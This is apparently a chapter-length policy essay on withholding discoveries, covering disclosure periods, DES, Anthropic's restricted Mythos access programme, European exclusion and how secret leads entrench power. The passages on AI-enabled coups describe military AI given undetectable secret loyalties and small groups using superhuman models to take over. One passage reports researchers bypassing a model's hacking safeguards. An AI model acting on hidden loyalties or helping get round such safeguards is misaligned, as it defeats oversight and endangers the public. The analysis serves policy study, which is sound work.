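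During the repair period that follows, the finder keeps quiet while the maker confirms the flaw and writes a *patch*, the new code that removes it. The finder also sets a deadline so that the maker cannot ignore the report indefinitely. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on its own bug-finding programme, finders in the software industry usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

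Publication comes last, after users have had time to install the patch. It lets other engineers learn from the mistake and lets anyone check whether the maker fixed it properly.

The head start protects outsiders when insiders can make the repair for them. If one company patches a browser, a billion copies may update automatically overnight, without their users needing to know about the flaw. When each organization has to make its own repair, the head start mainly protects insiders. A bank that hears early about the broken cipher can move its payments to another one, but a hospital that hasn't been told remains exposed.

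Meltdown and Spectre were two flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. Google researchers told the chip makers in June 2017, and the public found out in January 2018. Google, Amazon and Microsoft immediately announced that they had already protected most of their cloud customers, many of whom had not had to do anything. Smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news and only then could start protecting their customers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government.

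An attacker may also find the flaw during the repair period. If λ is again the yearly rate of rediscovery, the chance that nobody else finds the flaw within 90 days is about e^(−λ/4). That chance is 96% at the λ of 0.145 implied by the RAND study of exploits, 78% at a λ of 1, and 5% if rediscovery takes only a month on average. A second finder may be honest and do no harm, but when AI makes rediscovery fast, 90 days of silence could leave users unaware of a flaw that attackers already know about.

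### The cipher that IBM strengthened in secret

Insiders once protected almost everybody using knowledge they kept secret for about twenty years. In the early 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks around the world later used. While working on it, IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, which the NSA already knew about.

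The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the encrypted versions differ. In an ideal cipher, every possible difference would come out about equally often. If some come out more often, the attacker can use the pattern to learn about the key. DES does much of its scrambling with eight small lookup tables, and IBM chose the tables to make these patterns as weak as it could.

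Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). IBM had known of the attack by 1974. After talking to the NSA, it decided not to explain the tables, because an explanation would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and reduced the American lead in cryptography.

The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently found the attack and published it in 1990. It broke some other ciphers easily, but against the full DES it needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) blocks of text chosen by the attacker, far too many to collect in practice. Banks had therefore been protected for years against an attack they had never heard of. Designers of other ciphers got no such help, and in 1987 the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL that turned out to be very weak against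 this attack. Anyone who already knew the secret could have exploited this.

Critics also complained that the DES key was only 56 bits long, which gives about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. Few organizations besides an intelligence agency would have spent that much. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency had asked for 48 bits, IBM had wanted 64, and they compromised on 56. A 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long to search. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

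The NSA let IBM strengthen DES against differential cryptanalysis, which anyone might discover, but pressed for a key short enough to leave it open to a brute-force search that only wealthy organizations could afford. Outsiders in the 1970s could see the short key and the unexplained tables, and many suspected a trap in both. They were wrong about the tables, but nobody could show them that without revealing the attack the tables were designed to resist.

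### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start on a much larger scale in 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On April 7, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make the model generally available but would let selected organizations use it to repair their software.

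Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network company Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners received the model itself, not just a list of flaws, so they could look for flaws that nobody at Anthropic had seen.

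The partners were to use the model for defensive work and, as far as they could, share what they learned with each other. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million *tokens* (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organizations.

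One of the first flaws it described was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had already patched both. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the description of the flaw. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match and confirm that the company had the finding in April.

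By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, and its May update gives these numbers for the most serious flaws:

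| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic sent unchecked because maintainers asked for them directly. If the unchecked flaws are real and serious as often as the checked ones, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them. The Cloud Security Alliance counted flaws of every severity and found 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%.

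Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day repair periods had barely begun and that it had probably missed some patches. It also admitted adding to the work of people who already had too much. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the data and objected that the company was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details.

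Later disclosures only partly answered him. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and found that Anthropic had updated it only twice, both times in bulk. The dates in the ledger did not show when Anthropic had revealed each finding, so outsiders cannot tell how long the insiders' head start lasted. VulnCheck still considered AI tools very useful for finding flaws.

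### How access widened, and briefly closed

On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations to Project Glasswing. They were in over 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose partners whose code could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked, and for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months and thought hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such tools.

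A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for everyone and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it shut both models off for everyone, including Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws.

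The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls four days later, but Anthropic was still negotiating with officials about readmitting its other partners. A defender's head start therefore depended on both Anthropic and the government, and the government could cut off access in an evening.

In August Anthropic found a way to widen access without letting users query the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a list of flaws or a suggested patch, so the user cannot ask for an attack. In October the company sorted security professionals into three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

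### Europe's exclusion from Mythos

The first round of access to Mythos left out nearly every European authority. Haeck and Clark (2026) reported in Politico's *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model* that regulators were not involved while dozens of technology partners used the model to patch their systems. Of the eight European cybersecurity agencies Politico asked, only Germany's had talked to Anthropic. The German agency could not use the model, according to Heise's *Anthropic*, but Britain's AI Security Institute could.

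Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, argued in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis that Europe had brought this on itself. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place models on the European market. A model that can hack by itself would attract strict scrutiny, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Keeping Mythos in a closed preview may have avoided that. Britain had built a laboratory that could test sensitive models securely, while Europe had legal powers but no such laboratory. Ilves also thought that Washington no longer fully trusted its European allies. Companies could therefore cite European law to justify restricting access, and Washington could keep it restricted on national security grounds.

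Some evidence supports this. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, wrote that the leading laboratories preferred to have Britain's institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. But European law cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI faced the same law, yet the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the company offered the EU access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure over Mythos. Anthropic itself made Fable 5, which is built on the same model as Mythos 5, available worldwide a month before the European Commission could start enforcing the relevant rules.

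Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, took the opposite view from Ilves, saying that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). The list of launch partners included JPMorganChase but no European bank.

How much Europe lost depends on who fixes the software. When Microsoft patches Windows, European users get the patch too. But a European bank could not use Mythos to scan software it had written itself, and national agencies could not judge how urgently to warn their hospitals and power companies.

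The European Commission responded on July 7 with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission accepted that safety may justify restricting a model but objected that companies often failed to explain who got access and how. It promised a blueprint by the end of 2026 with criteria for different kinds of organization, security conditions, and plans for what to do if a company or a foreign government withdrew access. It also planned a secure platform for testing AI on cybersecurity tasks and, in 2027, a European capacity to evaluate models, which is close to what Ilves had asked for.

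The blueprint will not oblige any company to give anyone access to its models. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* noted that the plan has no legal force and that no leading AI laboratory has its headquarters in the EU. The Commission has a stronger tool in the AI Act, which has allowed it since August 2 to request access to a model for evaluation. This power is for checking whether a model is safe, and does not entitle a Polish power company to use it.

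ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, eventually gained access. Anthropic agreed in principle around the start of June, and in September the Commission confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5. Bertuzzi had written in July that ENISA already had restricted access, so the exact date it gained access is unclear. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, the process took five months from Anthropic's first announcement, whereas ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA could use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

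### Differential access

Glasswing resembles *differential access*, a policy that Ee, Covino and colleagues proposed a year earlier for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that developers should decide who may use an AI system's hacking abilities, and when, in a way that favours defenders. It suggests promoting access to abilities with little potential for harm as widely as possible. For riskier abilities, developers would give different users different levels of access. The most dangerous abilities would be closed by default to all but a few vetted users. Even then, defenders should get access first, so that they can prepare for attackers having similar abilities.

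On September 3, 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a warning about its hacking abilities. Anything defenders had not repaired by then was at greater risk.

The policy also needs to define who counts as a defender, which is hard. In April the NSA was using Mythos Preview, while CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American banks and power plants, had no access (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, and the agency had lost more than a third of its staff, so it may have been slow to arrange access. Still, the NSA, which also breaks into foreign systems, had the model before CISA, whose main job is defence. As Lohn points out, governments defend themselves partly by penetrating their rivals' networks. A promise to use a model only for defence may therefore rule out less than outsiders think.

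Lohn also observes that a target and its defender are often different organizations, since a company may buy its antivirus software from one firm and other protection from another. This is an argument for giving software makers and security companies access before the hospitals they serve. Ee and colleagues propose that developers consider both a defender's role and its *maturity*, roughly how well it runs its own security, because a careless partner could let the model or its findings leak. But selecting for maturity favours large, rich organizations, which were already the best protected.

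### Admission as patronage

A company that chooses who gets a valuable tool can also use that choice to reward friends. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI was also vetting researchers and organizations for a version of its GPT-5.5 model with fewer restrictions. Security companies with access can build products that companies without it may be unable to match.

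At least five of Glasswing's eleven launch partners (Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. A neutral committee asked to protect the most people would probably have picked those five too, so their selection is not good evidence of favouritism. The choice of the two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, is harder to judge, because they have many smaller competitors and Anthropic has not explained why it chose these two.

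Patronage can arise without any deliberate favour, because a partner that could lose its access has a reason to avoid criticizing the company that grants it. Partners are also among the few who could say whether the model's findings are as good as Anthropic reports. Published criteria for access and a right of appeal would reduce this pressure. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work, but in October it was still deciding admissions itself.

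### Those who cannot repair in time

Finding flaws faster helps only if repairs keep up. Suppose a project's two volunteers can patch 10 flaws a month and an AI system reports 50. After six months they have 240 unpatched flaws and a folder describing each one, which would be very useful to anyone who stole it. Reporting more slowly keeps the folder small, but it leaves the flaws in place for someone else to find.

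Money helps to some extent. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patching, but the grants are in credits for using Claude. Credits can buy suggested patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether each one is safe to install. Smaller organizations, as Lohn notes, cannot afford large security teams or the most talented people, so they may take months to install an available patch.

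Some equipment will never get a patch, because its maker has gone out of business or because an engineer would have to visit each device. Its owners gain nothing from a period of secrecy for repairs, but they could act on a warning that gives no technical detail. A hospital that cannot fix an old scanner can take it off the network if someone warns it before the 90 days are up.

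## How a temporary lead could become lasting control

Defenders who hear of a flaw first normally lose their advantage once everyone else has repaired it. *Entrenchment* happens when a holder turns a temporary lead into control that rivals and citizens can no longer undo. That control can outlast the secret. For example, a company that uses two years of exclusive knowledge to buy the only mine for an essential metal still owns the mine after everyone else learns the secret.

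### Routes from a lead to control

Holders can use one discovery to reach the next one sooner. If an oracle finds a way to halve its own running costs and the developer withholds the method, the developer can ask twice as many questions for the same money, and some of the answers may cut the cost again. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve found faster code for training the company's Gemini models, which shortened their training by 1%. That gain is too small to entrench anyone, but AI systems now do much more of the leading laboratories' research than they did then.

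A holder can also buy things that stay valuable after the secret is out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes companies or countries securing rare minerals, semiconductor materials and sites for power stations before anyone else sees their importance. They could also build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where ownership is legally unclear, or use their temporary influence to shape regulation. Suppose the cheaper chemical process needs a metal that has few uses today. The holder can buy the best deposits at today's price, and rivals who later learn the process will have to buy the metal from the holder. High prices would encourage rivals to look for other deposits and substitutes, and a government could tax the owner or break up the company, though it is less likely to do so if the government itself is the holder.

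The lead from an early start in a growing industry can also last. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories build more factories, and their number doubles about every two and a half years. A holder that began five years before its rivals would have about four times as many factories for as long as both kept growing at that rate.

A state could use withheld knowledge in a surprise attack. If it can forge the digital signatures that prove a military order is genuine, it might paralyse an enemy's forces for a day. The enemy would eventually replace the signature scheme, but by then it might have lost its missiles. This would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Whether a lead gives a state such an advantage depends less on the lead's size than on whether the state can use it to stop others from catching up. Secrecy may also provoke the other side to attack.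 MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a state which expects its rival to build an effective missile defence may feel pressure to strike first. A state that knows only that its rival is withholding something has to guess what it is, and may overestimate the threat.

Holders can gain political control by deciding what everyone else knows. Suppose a withholding body has ten results about the safety of a planned nuclear plant, six reassuring and four alarming, and any of them might help a saboteur. If it releases edited versions of only the six reassuring ones, voters will be misinformed even though everything it published is true. A minister who cannot read the file has to take the holder's word that a danger exists and that a particular measure will stop it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a scenario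 in which companies advise governments through "oracular" internal systems and gradually replace democratic institutions as the place where society makes its decisions. This could happen without anyone planning it, if a government keeps taking good advice that it has no way to check.

### Officials and their secrets

The German sociologist Max Weber described this kind of dependence in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. He compared a political leader facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. The officials have technical knowledge, which an outsider could acquire by studying. They also have what Weber called official knowledge, the facts they get through their files and position, which an outsider can't acquire by studying.

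Weber accepted that some secrecy is necessary, for example to keep military plans from an enemy or business plans from a competitor. But he argued that officials keep much more secret than this because secrecy protects their power, and that they prefer a poorly informed parliament. He proposed giving parliament the right to conduct its own inquiries and question officials and experts under oath.

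That remedy works less well for withheld AI discoveries. A parliamentary committee cannot ask for a file that it doesn't know exists, and it may need the holder's own experts or AI to understand the file. However, Weber was describing a tendency and did not measure its strength. Agencies compete, and officials leak. Some agencies also disclose things that it would suit them to keep secret, as the US government did with the 39 software flaws it reported for 2023.

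### A model of a growing lead

A simple model helps to show when a lead levels off and when it runs away. It is an illustration, like the earlier model of a fading secret. Suppose a single number can describe how advanced each side's technology is, such as how much useful work it gets from one computer. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the holder's number divided by the outsiders'. The two sides are equal when *x* is 0, and the holder is about 2.7 times ahead when *x* is 1. Let δ be the extra yearly growth that the holder gets from withheld knowledge, and κ the rate at which knowledge spreads to outsiders. Then:

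dx/dt = δ − κx

A bigger lead erodes faster because outsiders have more to copy. The lead stops growing when erosion equals the extra growth, at x = δ/κ. If the lead consists of many separate secrets that each add the same percentage, κ is the rate at which the holder loses a typical secret, or λ + μ in the earlier notation.

The table shows how many times ahead the holder would be with δ = 0.5, starting from equality.

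| Rate of spread, κ | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 24 | 148 |

After one year, the leads look almost the same whether knowledge spreads quickly or slowly, so an outsider who measured the lead then could hardly tell whether it would settle below 2 or pass 100.

So far, the extra growth δ has been constant, but if each discovery helps with the next, δ rises with the lead. Let δ = ax, where *a* measures how much a lead helps the holder to extend it. The equation becomes dx/dt = (a − κ)x, and the lead grows faster and faster if *a* is greater than κ. Suppose a holder starts 10% ahead, with κ = 0.5. If *a* is 0.4, the lead shrinks to less than 4% in ten years. If *a* is 1, the holder is about three times ahead after five years and more than a million times ahead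 after ten. No real technology would follow that curve for long, because the holder would run out of computers, energy or things to discover. The useful result is the threshold at a = κ, below which a small lead disappears and above which it becomes overwhelming.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, two economies follow the same accelerating path, but one is further along. The leader goes from 20 times the size of the other economy to about 150 times in one unit of time. The natural logarithm of this lead grows by 2 per unit of time, so δ is 2, and none of the leader's knowledge reaches the follower, so κ is 0. If κ were 0.5, the lead would still become enormous, but it would level off at about 55 times, so the example depends heavily on knowledge not spreading.

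### What is known about *a* and κ

The gap between leading laboratories and their rivals looks small if Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, as one of Reuters' sources suggested. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a given model by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, a 90-day lead amounts to a factor of about 1.3. When they also count larger training runs and improvements made after the main training, they put total progress at more than 30-fold a year, which would make a 90-day lead a factor of about 2.3.

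But the size of the gap is not enough to determine κ, because a lead of 1.3 could mean that knowledge spreads quickly or that the leader never had much extra growth. The speed at which rivals catch up after one company jumps ahead is more informative. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. Even if R1 had closed only half the gap, κ would have been about 2. But DeepSeek knew that the method worked and could study what o1 did. Outsiders have neither advantage with a discovery that nobody has announced, so κ is probably much lower for withheld knowledge.

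To keep a 10% lead, a laboratory would have to improve 21% a year faster than its rivals if κ is 2, but only 1% a year faster if κ is 0.1.

There is less evidence about *a*. Stix and colleagues consider a hypothetical company whose AI speeds up research so that its algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. This doubles the logarithmic growth rate, which matches their calculation that the company would do a year's work in six months, although they call it a tripling. The resulting δ is 1.1. In the long run, the company would be nine times as efficient as its rivals if κ were 0.5, but only 1.7 times as efficient if κ were 2. The ninefold figure is an assumption meant to give readers an intuition, and is not evidence of whether δ would keep rising.

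A lead may also become harder to extend. In the growth model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, doubling the level of technology makes further progress about five times slower for the same research effort, because people have already found the easier ideas. They also estimate that making technology progress ten times faster would take about 80 times as much thinking if the supply of laboratories and machines stayed the same. They still expect extremely fast progress because they think the amount of AI labour will grow much more than that. But rivals with similar computers would get most of this labour too. Growth that everybody shares does not change *x*, so very fast progress would not by itself widen one holder's lead.

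### A stronger AI or a withheld answer

Most writing about AI and lasting control concerns people who have a stronger AI than everyone else, not people who have only read its answers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the most detailed argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that nobody can seize a country alone, because even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the ministries, and these people can refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove this check.

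Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. The people who build military AI could give it a secret loyalty that no test detects and that it acts on only during the coup. Or a few senior people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to increase their power step by step until they could take over.

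Stix and colleagues explain why outsiders might not notice. Governments can watch a company build data centres, but an AI that improves its own software may become much more capable without any new buildings. In their example, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may start with harmless uses and drift into serving their own ends. In an ordinary company, misconduct on this scale would involve many employees and leave written records, but here the AI would do those employees' work.

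By the end of 2026, this argument needed some adjustment. If the NSA tests unreleased models as thoroughly as VandeHei reports, the most powerful American models are no longer hidden from the American government, only from the public and nearly every other government. The NSA's access makes a secret takeover by a company less likely, but it also adds officials to the people who could misuse these models.

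A withheld answer gives its holder much less than such a model would. A reviewer who has read how to break a cipher has no workforce, and cannot ask the text what to do when the victim changes ciphers. Stix and colleagues quote a comparison between early users of powerful AI and wartime codebreakers, whose success depended on very few people knowing about it. The comparison may fit withheld answers better than it fits an AI workforce. British codebreaking helped win the Second World War and stayed secret until the 1970s, but it did not stop Britain losing its position as a leading power.

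An oracle falls between a single answer and a full AI workforce. Its owner can keep asking questions and so adapt to what opponents do, but people still have to carry out the advice, and any of them may refuse or tell others about it. The loyal robot army in the coup argument therefore requires more than an oracle, although an oracle could explain how to build such an army.

Stix and colleagues distinguish between access for a whole company, for selected teams and for a handful of leaders. Giving fewer people access makes leaks less likely, so κ falls and the lead lasts longer, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice an abuse and object to it. A company that restricts a dangerous model to five executives for good security reasons also creates the conditions for the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Among other measures, they recommend sharing the most advanced systems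 with several independent parties, which is hard to combine with limiting a dangerous answer to as few people as possible.

### Monopoly or a race

Sharing everything could prevent a monopoly, but it could also start a race. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked what would happen if developers promptly published their code and ideas. Laboratories would then differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the front. This would make it less likely that a small group monopolizes the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI's founders gave that as a reason for starting the company. One of them, Elon Musk, argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

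But a leader in a close race would risk losing its lead by stopping. Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months and can be added only once an AI is finished. A developer who is a year ahead can do this work and stay in front, but one who is three months ahead would lose the lead to someone less careful. A safety measure that makes the AI slower creates the same problem. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one is to skip the precaution.

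As a rough estimate from the model of a growing lead, outsiders need about 11 months to reach the leader's present level if δ and κ are both 0.5 and their algorithms improve threefold a year. That is enough time for six months of safety work. If openness raises κ to 1, outsiders need only five and a half months, which is too short for that work.

Bostrom also considered a *singleton*, a world with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be a tyranny or a well-run democratic federation. Openness makes a singleton less likely, and he was not sure that this is good. Suppose biotechnology makes it cheap to create a destructive organism and very expensive to defend against it. If many independent powers had this ability, one of them would probably release such an organism eventually, by accident or on purpose. He tentatively concluded that a closer race would, overall, increase the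 risk of human extinction.

It is less clear whether secrecy favours those who already have power. Computing power is spread among many countries, money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. A breakthrough in algorithms depends more on luck and may happen in one small company. If everyone shares their algorithms, influence therefore depends more on existing wealth. But openness could also help a small group, because it might need to add only the last idea to what others had shared, while under complete secrecy it would have to discover everything itself.

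Bostrom was writing about openness in AI development, so his argument applies to only some withheld answers. Publishing a much cheaper training method would make the race between AI developers closer, but publishing a fault in a vehicle's brakes would not. Publishing the recipe for a weapon raises his worry about how many people could use it. He also separated openness about technical details from openness about a project's abilities, goals and plans. A developer could tell the public what its oracle can do, and who decides how to use it, without publishing any dangerous answers. This might lead a government to take over the project, since it would know when to step in.

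Some developers might hope to be open now and become secretive when their AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom thought this could avoid some drawbacks, but pointed out that openness is not a credible promise to share if the developer can reverse it at will.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country that could make atomic bombs from July 16, 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. If a secret technical lead easily turned into lasting control, the United States should have gained that control during these four years.

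American leaders hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, but the effect was closer to the opposite. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that at a reception in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes joked to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his "hip pocket" if Molotov did not stop stalling. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the historian David Holloway writes that Stalin feared the Americans would use the bomb to put pressure on him, and that he became more stubborn so as not to look weak. The monopoly made him more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise.

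President Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb. He came closest in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe after Stalin blockaded West Berlin, but the aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until the following May, so America's nuclear monopoly neither prevented it nor quickly ended it.

The bomb was also a less powerful military tool than people assumed. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. In the war plan they approved that December, American commanders expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe despite the bomb, and the Allies to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa as they had in the Second World War. But Holloway thinks the bomb gave the United States the confidence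 to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

Statistics on later crises suggest the same. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected 210 cases in which one state threatened another to make it do something. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their book, states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. Threatening a state that had no nuclear weapons of its own made no statistical difference to a nuclear state's success. The 20% comes from only ten successes in about 50 threats, so the gap between the two groups could be partly due to chance. Nuclear states may also make harder demands, or get what they want without threatening anyone, in which case the data would leave out their greatest successes.

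Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal usually prevailed. The think tank CNAS (2014) observed that both findings could be true, since nuclear weapons may be poor tools for coercion in general but still help against a weaker nuclear power. Kroenig's cases provide little evidence about a monopoly, because both sides had nuclear weapons.

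The United States gained little control from its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, partly because it chose not to press its advantage. During those years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. A more ruthless government might have tried this, or built bombs faster. The history shows that an exclusive weapon did not automatically produce control, but it offers limited reassurance because it doesn't show that such control was impossible.

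### How the monopoly ended

By destroying Hiroshima, the Americans revealed the most important secret about the atomic bomb, which was that it was possible. Two weeks later, on August 20, 1945, Stalin signed a decree that turned a small Soviet project into a crash programme. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the bomb, had already supplied many details. Historians generally think their spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

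The United States had also tried to corner the supply of uranium. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Here a holder of withheld knowledge seized a scarce resource before others understood its value, and the shortage slowed the Soviet project considerably. But uranium had seemed rare mainly because few people had looked for it. Once they had a reason to look, they found plenty, including in Soviet Central Asia.

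Groves expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did. In the autumn of 1945 he gave estimates of seven to ten years, five to 20, and 15 to 20. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take about five years. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. As Gordin points out, people with more access to secret information tended to give longer and less accurate estimates. Groves knew about the uranium and how hard the engineering had been, but he underestimated how far Stalin would go and seems to have ignored the spies. The military services made forecasts that suited them. The air force, which would deliver the bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it later.

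A withholding body could easily make Groves's mistake. Its members know how hard it was to get an answer, and they may conclude that nobody else will get it soon.

The United States kept its lead after losing its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, and the United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union did. But the lead mattered less and less, because by the mid-1950s leaders on both sides understood that a nuclear war would be unacceptable, whoever had more bombs.

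### How the United States cut off Britain

Britain had been working on an atomic bomb before it joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner in 1943. That August, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec that neither country would use the weapon against third countries without the other's consent. In September 1944 they agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full cooperation would continue after the war. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2009) recounts that the Americans asked for British consent to use the bomb against Japan, as the Quebec agreement required. The British formally gave it in July 1945, and Churchill confirmed it to Truman in person at Potsdam later that month.

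On August 1, 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. It made information about designing atomic weapons and producing their material secret by default, and effectively ended the exchange of that information with every other country, including Britain. Most members of Congress had never heard of the wartime agreements with Britain. American officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park agreement because it had been filed with naval papers, apparently because the project's British code name, Tube Alloys, sounded naval. Senator McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if Congress had known of the Quebec agreement.

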